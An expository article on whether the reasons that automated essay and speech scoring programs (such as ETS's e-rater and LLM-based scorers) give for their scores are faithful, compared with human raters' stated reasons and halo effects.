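# Whether the reasons given for automated essay and speech scores are the real ones

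## How automated scores and their explanations are produced

In automated scoring, computer programs mark essays and spoken answers. Examination boards use it for large tests, and schools use it for classroom practice. Many of the programs now give the learner a reason along with the mark. That reason can describe an essay correctly even if it had no effect on the score.

*Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) reprints, from a public collection, a short essay by a school student learning English. The student wants to open a store and support a family with it, and explains that "ive awlays had a passhine for shoes and high branded things". The essay's score is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. A program might also give it a 3 and add one sentence: "The plan is clear, but frequent spelling and grammar errors hold the essay back." Most teachers would accept that sentence because the essay does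 contain those errors, but whether it correctly explains the score depends on how the program works, which nobody can learn by rereading the essay. If the errors lowered the score, the same essay without them should score higher. If the program only counted words, a corrected version of the same length would get another 3, and the explanation would be false. A counterfactual test changes one thing in a response in this way to see whether the score changes.

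A test's construct is the ability its makers want to measure, such as writing an argument or speaking intelligibly. The rubric is the written criteria and level descriptions for scoring responses, and a rater is a person who applies it. Wang and colleagues compared the rubrics of five English tests and found that all of them covered accuracy, complexity of language, and organization, while other criteria varied. The rubric for the PTE Academic test includes a length of 200 to 300 words, so length is a legitimate reason for a score there, though other tests may not include it in their criteria.

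A feature is a measurable property of a response, such as its word count, its error rate or, in speech, how often the speaker pauses. The scoring model is the formula or trained network that turns the response into a score. Feedback is comments or advice that a learner receives with or after the score, and a rationale is a written statement of why the response received that score. "Check your spelling" is feedback and can be good advice however the model produced the score, whereas "Spelling errors held the essay back" is a rationale and is accurate only if spelling errors lowered the model's score.

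A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it identifies what determined the score. This distinction comes from research on explaining language software in general. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned against conflating the two. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If a panel of teachers finds a program's rationales convincing, that therefore shows only that the rationales are plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness graded by degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. Faithfulness still cannot be measured directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers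 rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary by task or model.

### Page's trins and proxes

Since the field began, the quantities a scoring program uses have differed from the qualities that matter. In December 1964 Ellis Page's group at the University of Connecticut began Project Essay Grade, a study of whether a computer could mark school essays. Page's 1967 account of the work, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, used the terms "trin" and "prox". A trin is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A prox is something the computer can measure that approximates a trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

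For the first trial, at least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Page's group programmed 30 proxes, including essay length, commas, spelling errors and average word length, and used multiple regression to find the weights for them that best predicted the teachers' ratings. The weighted proxes correlated .71 with those ratings. In a stricter check, the group derived weights from half of the essays and used them to grade the other half. Page printed the correlations among the computer and four human judges, which ran from .44 to .61, and invited readers to guess which judge was the machine.

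Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order and that the immediate aim was to simulate human judgment "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". Writing suitable comments for the student was harder, and Page expected that some cases would tax any foreseeable system. In the project's first full year, Davis (1965) criticized its papers in *Look Upon Ayodha*, a memorandum for the Educational Testing Service (ETS). Page's position had barely changed thirty years later, when Education Week (1995) quoted Page as saying that the goal was to measure the trins but that the proxes "do a good job".

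### Three kinds of scorer

Feature-based scorers still work much as Page's did. People decide what to measure, software measures it, and a regression on raters' scores sets the weights. The best-known example is e-rater, the ETS engine behind the classroom service Criterion. Its features cover grammar, usage, mechanics and the organization of discourse, according to the survey of the field in Hua's *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026). Anyone who has the formula can recompute a score and see how much each feature contributed.

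Nobody chooses the features a trained neural network uses. Developers usually start from a model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and train it further on scored essays until its predictions come close to the raters' scores. The result is stored as millions of numbers, none of them labelled as "spelling" or anything similar. Some facts about these scorers still follow from their design. BERT and several related models accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), as Hua notes, and developers commonly cut off the rest of the essay, as Wang and colleagues did. If the cut removes the final paragraph, any remark about that paragraph is false as an explanation of the score, because the model never received it.

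The newest kind of automated scorer is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that receives the rubric, the essay and an instruction to score. It needs no scored essays for training. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, used 18 openly available models to score 1,000 essays by US students in grades 6 to 10 this way. A single request asked for both a whole-number score from 1 to 6 and a one-sentence rationale. They put the cost with Gemma-4-31B, one of the better models, at about 29 cents per thousand essays, including the rationales.

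Some systems combine these methods, including Hua's own, which has an LLM summarize each essay and then passes the summary, along with hand-chosen features of the original text, to a trained classifier. An explanation of its scores would have to account for what the summary left out, and Hua found that summaries lost more from the better essays.

### Four ways to attach an explanation

Any of these scorers can come with an explanation. What could make the explanation false depends on how it is connected to the score.

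A score is most closely connected to the stated reasons when it is calculated from them. If a program marks organization, grammar and other traits separately, then adds up the marks and reports them, a low mark for organization certainly lowered the total. But the mark can still be mislabeled. In 1966, Page's project collected teachers' ratings of 256 essays on ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity, and predicted all five traits from the same 30 proxes. The prediction for creativity correlated .71 with the teachers' ratings. If a student's total had been the sum of those five predictions, "you lost marks on creativity" would have been arithmetically correct, even though the computer had measured only things like word length and punctuation.

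Another method takes the reasons from the scoring features. A formula produces the score, and a program turns the largest contributions into words, so that a low word count becomes "develop your ideas further". That message names a trin (the quality of interest) when the formula used only a prox (its measurable stand-in), so a student who develops ideas well in few words will receive a false reason. The explanation can also mislead if it is based on a feature's correlation with the ratings instead of its weight in the formula. Among Page's proxes, the count of common words had one of the strongest correlations with the ratings, −.48, but its weight was only −.07, probably because word length already carried most of the same information. "Too many common words" would therefore describe the low-rated essays well but explain very little of how the formula scored them. Neural scorers have no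 named features, so analysts use estimates such as SHAP values, which assign each feature an averaged share of a prediction, or a simpler surrogate model that imitates the scores.

The comments on a response may also come from a separate tool, either a grammar checker or a second language model, that has no access to the scorer's workings. These comments can all be correct about the essay even if they have nothing to do with the mark. Jacovi and Goldberg use nearly this arrangement, a text generator trained on human-written explanations, as their example of a method whose output is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. The comments may be useful as feedback, but it is false to present them as the reason for the score.

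Finally, one model can write both the score and the reasons, as in Rangel and Davalos's experiment. An LLM produces text in sequence, and their format puts the score first, so the rationale cannot have helped to produce the score. At best, it accurately reports how the score was produced. If the reasons come first, they can influence the score, though other influences remain. One prompt in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) includes the essay's word count and other counts, with a note that higher values typically mean a higher score, before the request for an explanation and a score. An explanation that mentioned only ideas and grammar could leave out a cue that the prompt had supplied, and it would probably still read well. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that LLMs' explanations of themselves are plausible by default, because training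 on human writing rewards human-like answers.

Even when one model produces both the score and the explanation, later processing can change the score so that the explanation no longer accounts for it. Rangel and Davalos found that LLM scores cluster in the middle of the scale. They tried a correction that combines the average score from the three best models with the logarithm of the essay's length, then applies cut-points learned from 100 human-scored essays. All three models had given one 610-word essay a 3. Its combined value was 3.68, above the cut-point of 3.43, so the correction raised its score to 4 (the human score was 5). By their published coefficients, an essay with the same three 3s and fewer than about 500 words would have stayed at 3. Each model had written its sentence to explain a 3, so none of those sentences could account for the length adjustment that raised the score to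 4. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature where the decision matters.

### Why agreement does not reveal the reasons

Developers mostly judge a scorer by how closely its scores match those of raters. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalizes large gaps more than small ones:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{all}}}$$

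Here $D_{\text{same}}$ is the average squared difference between the rater's score and the program's score for the same essay. $D_{\text{all}}$ is the average squared difference over every pairing of a rater's score with a program's score, whether or not they belong to the same essay. It shows how large the gaps would be if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Research papers usually write the formula with a table of counts and weights, which gives the same result, but this version is easy to work out by hand for a few essays. As an example, two programs score four invented essays on a scale from 1 to 4. One awards a point for every full hundred words. The other uses only the number of errors per hundred words, giving a 1 for ten or more, a 2 for seven to nine, a 3 for four to six, and a 4 for fewer than four.

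| Essay | Words | Errors per 100 words | Rater | Length scorer | Error scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 250 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 350 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 450 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences between the rater's scores and the length scorer's are 0, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.5. Pairing each of the rater's scores with each of the length scorer's makes sixteen pairs, with an average squared difference of 2.5. QWK is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. A program that matched the rater on B and D but gave A a 4 and C a 1 would have the same number of exact matches but a QWK of −0.8. A program that gave every essay a 3 would be within one point of the rater on three of the four essays, but its QWK would be 0.

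The length scorer and the error scorer agree perfectly, with a QWK of 1, although they have no features in common. Both give essay D a 4, but "few errors" is a faithful explanation only of the error scorer's 4. No agreement statistic computed on these four essays can distinguish the programs, because the longer essays happen to contain fewer errors. A fifth essay with 450 words and 12 errors per hundred words would distinguish them, because the length scorer would give it a 4 and the error scorer would give it a 1.

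Real essays come close to this toy case, since a program that only counts words can nearly pass the usual test. In operational scoring, a QWK above .70 generally counts as acceptable, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026). *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) reports that two human raters reach .745 on ASAP 2.0, the collection Rangel and Davalos used. Rangel and Davalos found that essay length alone, with cut-points set from 100 scored essays, reached .688. The best of their 18 open models, without any such adjustment, reached .604.

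Closer agreement with human raters does not mean better reasons for the scores either. On essays from the TOEFL test, Wang and colleagues measured a QWK of .736 for a trained BERT scorer and .380 for GPT-4 given only the rubric. When they shuffled the sentences across each whole essay, GPT-4's scores fell by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale, and BERT's fell by 0.01. Sentence order is only one part of organization, but the comment "well organized" would have had little basis if attached to a BERT score.

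A small study suggests that LLMs can give the same score as a human rater without giving the same reasons. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared the written reasons of seven LLMs with those of one rater for 30 student emails in Chinese. When a model and the rater gave the same score, the average similarity of their reasons ranged from .43 to .60 across models, where 1 means identical meaning. It was about the same, .42 to .62, when their scores differed by one point. Similarity to a rater's reasons is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

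Correlations between scores and features can also mislead by suggesting a reason that was not at work. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) examined six LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare responses. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with median correlations between .60 and .74. Longer answers to a given question tended to cover more of the rubric's criteria, and the judges were apparently scoring that coverage rather than length. One family of answer sheets ran 2.3 times as long as another and earned almost the same average score, .868 against .875. Length would therefore have been a false explanation for a high score, even though it predicted scores within a question.

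## How well human raters' reasons explain their own scores

Automated rationales replace comments by teachers and examiners, so it is natural to compare how faithful the two are. Testing organizations routinely check whether raters agree on scores. It is harder to check whether a rater's stated reasons are the real ones, and researchers have mostly relied on think-aloud studies, in which raters say what they are thinking while they score.

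### What raters say while they score

Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, studied raters of an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. Lumley chose four experienced, reliable raters from the 65 accredited for the test. Each thought aloud while scoring 24 texts, two by each of 12 candidates. They gave marks from 0 to 5 for task fulfilment, conventions of presentation (such as spelling and layout), cohesion and organization, and grammatical control.

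On the whole, the raters seemed to follow the rubric. They took the four categories in turn, and 89% of their 3,747 comments during scoring were about features the rubric mentions. Their scores agreed reasonably well, with correlations between pairs of raters ranging from .71 to .91.

Raters' reasons did not always explain their scores on harder texts. One candidate wrote a very short but appropriate answer. A rater thought it matched the description of a 4 for task fulfilment and remarked, "I don't know why I wouldn't give it a four", but felt that a text at that level should have more in it. The rubric has no criterion for length or quantity of ideas, so the rater looked for a mark to take off in the other categories and eventually lowered the presentation score, citing "a couple of spelling errors". Lumley calls this a "feeble pretext". The text did contain the errors, so a candidate who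 was given that reason could have checked it and found it accurate.

Another task asked candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition, but some argued instead that they deserved to win it. Lumley compared four raters' marks for task fulfilment on two such texts. One rater gave both a 1 for irrelevance. A second gave the first text a 2 and the other a 3, after recalling that the first candidate "hardly wrote anything at all". A third worried about clarity and did not mention relevance, and a fourth objected to the relevance of only one text. All four had received training on how to treat relevance.

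Lumley concluded that raters form a complex impression on first reading and then use the rubric's wording to justify their scores. The evidence comes from scripts Lumley selected because their original scores were statistically surprising, so it shows that good raters sometimes work this way but not how often. On an easy script, the impression and the rubric lead to the same score, and we can't tell from a recording which of them produced it.

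Cumming, Kantor and Powers (2001), in *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks*, deliberately gave their raters no rubric. Ten people who had taught English as a second or foreign language each scored 60 essays from 1 to 6 while thinking aloud. Seven experienced raters of native speakers' writing later scored 40 of the essays. Even without a rubric, eight of the ten teachers said that rating scales they had used before influenced them at least slightly.

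The teachers also answered a questionnaire about what makes examination writing effective. Nine named organization, nine named the expression of ideas, and seven named grammar and vocabulary. But in the recordings, 36.4% of their coded decisions concerned language, only 19.6% concerned rhetoric and ideas, and the rest concerned managing the rating itself. For the raters of native speakers' writing, the figures were 28.3% for language and 33.6% for rhetoric and ideas. These counts don't measure how much each factor influenced the scores, since an essay can contain thirty errors but has only one overall structure. Still, the questionnaire would have been a poor guide to what the teachers spent their time on.

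Raters' attention seemed to shift from language errors in the weakest essays to ideas and rhetoric in the best. This fits an earlier remark by Vaughan, quoted in Erdosy (2001), that raters "do not, like computers, internalize a predetermined grid that they apply uniformly". Even think-aloud recordings are incomplete, and Cumming and colleagues describe theirs as "often just glimpses of the criteria people actually used".

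### Whether people know their own reasons

In the classic psychological account, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people name a plausible cause, and they are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 152 students read an extract from the novel *Rabbit, Run*, some in a version without a graphic description of a baby's messy crib. Deleting the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Readers of the shortened version predicted much the same effect, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared idea of what moves readers. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations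 in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not give a general error rate.

Newer evidence is more favourable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, which differed on nine attributes. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each attribute, then compared the estimates with the person's own account. The correlations averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 for films. People were also more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices.

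Essay raters have a harder task than these participants, who were given the attributes. A rater has to judge how well organized an essay is before giving that judgment any weight, and the rater's overall impression of the essay can affect the judgment.

### Halo

Halo occurs when one overall impression affects scores that should be separate. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the cold version tended to find the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They insisted that these features had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike had affected how they judged the features.

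In essay scoring, researchers usually look for halo in the correlations between criterion scores. Suppose that a rater's mark for organization is the sum of a part $G$ that it shares with the mark for grammar and a part $S$ of its own, and that the grammar mark has the same structure. If the separate parts are unrelated to each other and to $G$, and vary equally, the correlation between the two marks is

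$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(S)}$$

A correlation of .80 between the two marks would mean that 80% of the variation in each comes from the shared part, $G$. But $G$ may come from the essays, because students who organize well also tend to write grammatically, or from the rater, whose general opinion affects both marks. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call the first true halo and the second illusory halo, and say that separating them is an intricate problem. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotapes, and even large differences in how far the qualities really overlapped had only a small effect on the correlations between their ratings. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the skills themselves are correlated.

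Scores on different criteria can correlate because the skills overlap or because a rater's general opinion affects all the marks, an effect called illusory halo. Having different people score different criteria prevents one person's opinion from affecting every mark, while any correlation from overlapping skills remains. In *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers had four groups of raters score a single criterion each, while a fifth group gave each response several criterion scores. They found evidence of illusory halo when one rater gave several scores, and at best two distinguishable factors in the criterion scores. A longer list of separate marks would suggest finer distinctions than those scores contained.

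Experiments can also show which quality of an essay affects the marks for its other qualities. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, 51 trainee teachers assessed four essays by learners of English in which the researchers had manipulated the spelling errors. Poorer spelling lowered the ratings of almost all the other characteristics. This counterfactual test of human raters shows that some of their marks for a given criterion depended on something other than that criterion.

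*Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 trainee teachers' marks with experts' marks on stories by sixth-grade learners of English. Spelling and vocabulary were the main sources of halo effects, in which a text's quality on one criterion influences its marks on others. The trainees' marks for communicative effect, grammatical complexity and grammatical correctness did not depend on the text's quality on the criterion being marked, and mostly followed other criteria. Trainees may well be more prone to halo effects than professional raters, and the comparison assumes that the experts' marks are free of them.

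Some influences on a score lie outside the essay. *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* analyzed 6,300 judgments by 315 trainee teachers. It found a halo effect, and also that the teachers judged essays more harshly when the set as a whole was better. A rater's comment on one essay would probably not mention the other essays.

The halo effect limits what a criterion-by-criterion explanation can tell a student. A teacher might give a badly spelled essay a 2 for organization but give the same essay a 3 if the spelling were correct. The 2 does lower the total, but the student could rearrange the paragraphs without gaining a mark, whereas correcting the spelling would raise the organization score. A scoring model trained on such marks is likely to learn the same pattern, and research in 2026 found the halo effect in LLM judges too.

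### Testing the passages that tutors cite

Raters often support a mark by pointing to passages in the essay. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) examines how much these passages contribute to the mark. It uses 400 grading records in which ten tutors marked 100 stories by secondary school students. The tutors marked each story on ten criteria, for a total out of 40, and linked passages to the criteria. The researchers reconstructed a score from each record, then did so again with parts of the record removed. They report that removing a criterion changed the score substantially but removing cited passages hardly changed it, and they suggest that the passages may mainly be justifications added afterwards.

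That would be an important addition to Lumley's findings, but the formula for the reconstructed score largely guarantees the result. It gives each criterion the value

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m}{M}$$

where $m$ is the tutor's mark for the criterion, $M$ is the maximum mark and $n$ is the number of passages cited. If the tutor cited none, $p$ is 0. The fraction $m/M$ is the same for every passage, so averaging it over the passages simply gives $m/M$ again.

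In one record, a tutor cited four passages for the criterion "Characters" and gave a third of the available marks. The formula counts each passage as a third and averages them, which gives a third. The result would be the same if three of the passages were deleted, or if all four were replaced with random sentences from the story. Deleting all four reduces the value to 0, the same as removing the criterion. Whatever the tutor was thinking, deleting passages changes the value only when none are left. Talsania and colleagues give no figure for the effect of deleting passages.

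The result for criteria is also mostly arithmetic, because the reconstructed score is a weighted sum of these values and removing one removes its share. The weights depend partly on how much each value varies between essays, and the reported variation is doubtful. The paper gives a standard deviation of 1.00 for one criterion, which is impossible for values between 0 and 1. To confirm that some criteria matter more, the researchers removed each one, grouped the criteria by how far the score fell, and then compared the groups by removing criteria again. The score fell by an average of about 25% for one group and less than 1% for the other, but the groups were bound to differ because the researchers had formed them using the same test on the same records.

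The findings that hold up describe how tutors differ. In an analysis of variance, the tutor's identity accounted for 6.8% of the variation in scores, although the degrees of freedom imply that this analysis covered only 183 records on 50 essays. One group of tutors cited an average of 1.68 passages per essay for accuracy, and another cited 0.68. The numbers of passages cited under the various criteria explained only 16% of the variation in total scores. The passages may still be relevant, since a tutor can cite a passage to praise it or to criticize it.

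Talsania and colleagues say that their tests do not identify what caused the tutors' scores. To identify the cause, researchers could change a cited passage in the essay and have comparable tutors mark both versions, as in the spelling experiment.

### What to demand of a machine

The main argument against holding a program to a higher standard is that people accept reasons from teachers and examiners without testing whether they are the real ones. German law, for example, requires examiners to give candidates the essential reasons for a grade but not a reason for every point, as Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*. A school that rejected a program for failing a test its teachers had never taken might leave students with less feedback and no better reasons. Also, if raters' marks for organization were largely general impressions, a faithful explanation of the marks given by a program trained on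 their scores would have to be similarly vague.

One reason to hold programs to a higher standard than human raters is that programs are much easier to test. A rater who sees an essay twice may remember it or compare it with the previous script, as one of Lumley's raters did. A program can score thousands of altered copies separately and at little cost, and if its scores vary between runs, the tester can score each copy several times and average the results.

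The second difference is scale. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of .96, since individual quirks tend to cancel out. Running the same program 17 times would not remove a quirk that is present in every run, and every candidate would be exposed to it.

These differences justify testing the reasons a program gives, but not demanding a complete explanation of every score, which no rater provides. If a program's developer tells students that spelling errors lowered their scores, the developer should correct the spelling in a sample of essays, score them again and publish how often the scores rise.

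## Essay scores built from measured features

When the weights of a feature-based scorer are known, a tester can compare each feature's effect on the score with the comments the learner received. ETS's e-rater is a good case to study because ETS researchers have described its features and how it combines them.

### What e-rater measures

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes ten features. Four are rates of faults in grammar, usage (such as a wrong article), mechanics (such as punctuation) and style (such as repeated words). Two more, organization and development, rely on software that labels parts of the essay as introductory material, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. The organization feature compares these parts with a standard five-paragraph essay, and the development feature is their average length. Another two features measure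 how common the essay's words are and how many letters they have. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays on the same topic that raters have scored.

ETS has since added to this list. Its *How the e-rater Engine Works* lists credit for idiomatic phrasing, and one of its leaflets lists discourse coherence and sentence variety.

The formula first standardizes each feature, which means expressing it as a number of standard deviations above or below the average essay. It then takes a weighted average and converts the result to the test's scale:

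$$\text{score} = a + b\sum_k w_k z_k, \qquad z_k = \frac{x_k - \text{mean}_k}{\text{SD}_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the essay's value on feature $k$, $z_k$ is the standardized value and $w_k$ is the weight. The constants $a$ and $b$ give the scores the same average and spread as a human rater's scores. Feature $k$ therefore moves the score by $b\,w_k z_k$ points from the average.

A feature's name can mislead even when the formula is known. To calculate the grammar feature, the software adds 1 to the number of errors, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm, so each halving of the adjusted error rate improves the feature by the same amount. In a 300-word essay with nine grammar errors, correcting five halves the rate, from 10/300 to 5/300. In an essay of the same length with only one error, correcting it also halves the rate, from 2/300 to 1/300. Extending an error-free essay from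 300 to 600 words has the same effect, lowering the rate from 1/300 to 1/600, although there was no error to correct.

### Where the weights come from

The weights usually come from a regression on raters' scores. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett objected that developers often run a separate regression for each topic, so the weights and even the features can change between topics. Attali and Burstein similarly worried that a feature might raise a writer's score in one model and lower it in another. They therefore used the same small set of features in every model and let experts set or limit the weights.

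In a test on more than 25,000 essays from school classes, the GMAT business-school admission test and the TOEFL, scores from one fixed set of weights, averaged across the programs, matched a second human rater's scores about as well as scores from weights fitted to each topic. A single set of weights is convenient for developers, but formulas that perform equally well can lead to different reasons for the same low score, as with the length scorer and the error scorer in the earlier example.

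In the regressions, organization and development generally had the largest weights. The two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with earlier essays on the topic had only 15% of the total weight on average. Crossley, Kyle and colleagues (2014), in *Linguistic microfeatures to predict L2 writing proficiency*, cite Enright and Quinlan's 2010 account, in which organization and development together made up 61% of the e-rater score.

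### How much of organization and development is length

A learner who reads that organization and development dominate the score might expect it to depend mainly on the plan of the essay and the quality of its support. The definitions are much narrower. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, define organization as the logarithm of the number of discourse units (the labelled parts of the essay) and development as the logarithm of their average length. If the units cover the whole essay, the two features add up to the logarithm of its length:

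$$\log(\text{units}) + \log\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{units}}\right) = \log(\text{words})$$

The figures that Zhong and colleagues report fit this identity. Essays by the language model GPT-4o averaged 2.457 for organization and 3.794 for development, which corresponds to about 12 units of 44 words each, or roughly 520 words. The essays' actual length was slightly over 500 words.

In the scoring formula the two features have different weights, so their sum is not exactly length. If $p$ and $q$ are the weights after dividing by each feature's standard deviation, the combined contribution is

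$$p\log(\text{units}) + q\log\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{units}}\right) = q\log(\text{words}) + (p-q)\log(\text{units})$$

The right-hand side contains only the essay's length and its number of units. Adding a paragraph of typical length therefore raises measured organization, and adding sentences to existing paragraphs raises measured development, whether or not the new material supports the argument.

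The 2006 version of organization was less open-ended, because it gave no credit for main points beyond the third. Attali and Burstein also said they had taken great care to keep the features "relatively independent of essay length". But each feature can be fairly independent of length by itself even though the two together largely reproduce it.

The weights given to the features affect how much essay length influences the score. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, found that weighting all features equally kept the scores just as reliable but significantly reduced their correlation with length. Some correlation is reasonable, since fluent writers produce more text in a fixed time and longer essays are therefore often better. But a low development score means that the parts of the essay were short, so a student should not take it as a judgment that the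 ideas were thin.

### Which version is in use

ETS has used e-rater since 1999. In June 2026, Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, still called it ETS's automated scoring engine, but neither that article nor ETS's descriptions of the engine give a current version number. A tester needs that number because feature definitions can change, as the definition of organization did between 2006 and 2024. A student given an explanation based on the older definition could read that a fourth main point earned nothing when the newer formula had given credit for it.

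According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Turnitin is no longer supporting the ETS e-rater grammar service* (2024), Turnitin removed e-rater's grammar comments from its products at the end of 2024 because ETS was ending support for the service. Students could see these comments in their Turnitin reports, but instructors could not. A student might reasonably have taken them as reasons for a mark that the instructor gave without seeing them.

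For the TOEFL, *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, 2025) describes "proprietary" scoring engines without calling them e-rater. It pairs phrases from the rubric with examples of the features the engines use. For "well-elaborated explanations", it lists the number of sentences, discourse coherence and similarity to the question. *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren, 2026) objects that a writer could raise the values of such features with a longer, loosely related answer or with stock linking phrases. IELTS, a competing test, published Ren's comparison, but readers can check the point against the manual's lists. These lists give no weights, so an outsider cannot work out how much the number of sentences contributed to any particular score.

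### What Criterion tells the learner

In Criterion, e-rater provides the score and a set of writing-analysis tools provides the comments. The tools and the scoring formula share much of their software. Deane and Quinlan (2010) explain in *What Automated Analyses of Corpora Can Tell Us About Students’ Writing Skills* that the formula uses broad features, while the comments use the narrower measures from which most of those features are built.

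The table compares the two, using Attali and Burstein's 2006 description.

| | What Criterion comments on | What e-rater's formula uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback with a weight** | Errors in grammar, usage and mechanics | The error rate in each category |
| | Faults of style, such as repeated words | The rate of style faults |
| | A missing introduction, main point, supporting idea or conclusion | Organization |
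| **Feedback without its own weight** | The particular kind of grammar error | Only the total for grammar |
| | The presence of a thesis statement | Not named among the parts whose absence lowers organization |
| | A fourth main point | No extra credit |
| **Weight without described feedback** | None | Average length of the essay's parts (development) |
| | None | Word length and how common the words are |
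| | None | Similarity to the vocabulary of earlier essays |

In 2006 the last group included development, one of the two most heavily weighted features, so a student could correct everything that Criterion had marked and still not know that short paragraphs had lowered the score. The group may now be smaller, because later descriptions mention feedback on vocabulary and development.

Criterion's comments are also better evidence about an essay than about its writer. Attali and Burstein compared pairs of essays by almost 2,000 students. The e-rater scores for the two essays correlated .59, about the same as the correlation for the average of two human raters' scores, but most single features correlated only in the mid-.40s. A comment that an essay has few supporting ideas may be accurate and may explain its score, but it takes evidence from more than one essay to show that the writer has trouble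 supporting ideas.

### A worked comparison

The following numbers are invented. A program uses four standardized features, and a learner's essay is average on two of them.

| Feature | Weight | Standard deviations from average | Effect on weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | .50 | −0.8 | −.40 |
| Organization | .25 | 0 | 0 |
| Vocabulary | .15 | 0 | 0 |
| Grammar | .10 | −1.0 | −.10 |

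The feedback lists the grammar errors first, perhaps because the learner is furthest below average on that feature. Grammar did lower the score, so the comment is true, but grammar accounts for only a fifth of the loss and development accounts for the rest.

Suppose the average essay scores 3.7, each unit of the weighted total is worth 1.5 points, and the program reports whole numbers. The learner's total is −0.50, so the score is 3.7 − 0.75 = 2.95, which rounds to 3. Raising grammar to the average would give 3.10, and raising it to one standard deviation above the average would give 3.25, both of which still round to 3. Raising development to the average would give 3.55, which rounds to 4.

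The order of the reasons can also depend on which essay the learner's is compared with. The learner lost nothing on organization against an average essay. Against an essay one standard deviation above average on every feature, the learner loses .90 for development, .25 for organization, .20 for grammar and .15 for vocabulary, so organization now ranks above grammar. Both lists are faithful to the formula, so a learner who is told why they lost marks should know which essay the program used for comparison.

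Actual revisions rarely change only one feature. Deleting a sentence full of errors improves the error rate but shortens a paragraph, so it can lower the score. To find out how a revision would change the score, the tester should run the revised essay through the whole program instead of relying on one row of the table.

### What the features leave out

A faithful account of the score can still omit much of what the rubric describes. According to Deane and Quinlan, language software handles mechanical features most easily and has difficulty with deeper ones, such as the quality of an argument. They say e-rater has "relatively little representation of higher order cognitive skills" and may miss ideas and voice. Its validity depends on the tendency of students who write fluently and accurately to argue well too.

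Attali and Burstein offered strong evidence for that connection. They found a correlation of .97 between e-rater's scores and human scores on different essays by the same students, after correcting for the unreliability of both sets of scores, and concluded that the two methods measured nearly the same construct. They also cited a 1979 study that found a corrected correlation of .90 between a multiple-choice test of written English and actual writing tasks. The multiple-choice scores could not have been based on the organization of an essay, so a high correlation with writing scores does not show that organization is the reason for a score.

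Crossley and colleagues built their own six-feature model, separate from e-rater, which explained 60% of the variation in human scores for a test set of TOEFL essays. They then examined 20 essays on which the model and human raters differed by at least two points. The essays that the model scored higher than the raters did contained a greater variety of words and more perfect-tense verbs. Those that the raters scored higher were more coherent and idiomatic, with better spelling and more varied and accurate sentences. Twenty essays are too few to measure how common such differences are, but they show which qualities this kind of formula can miss.

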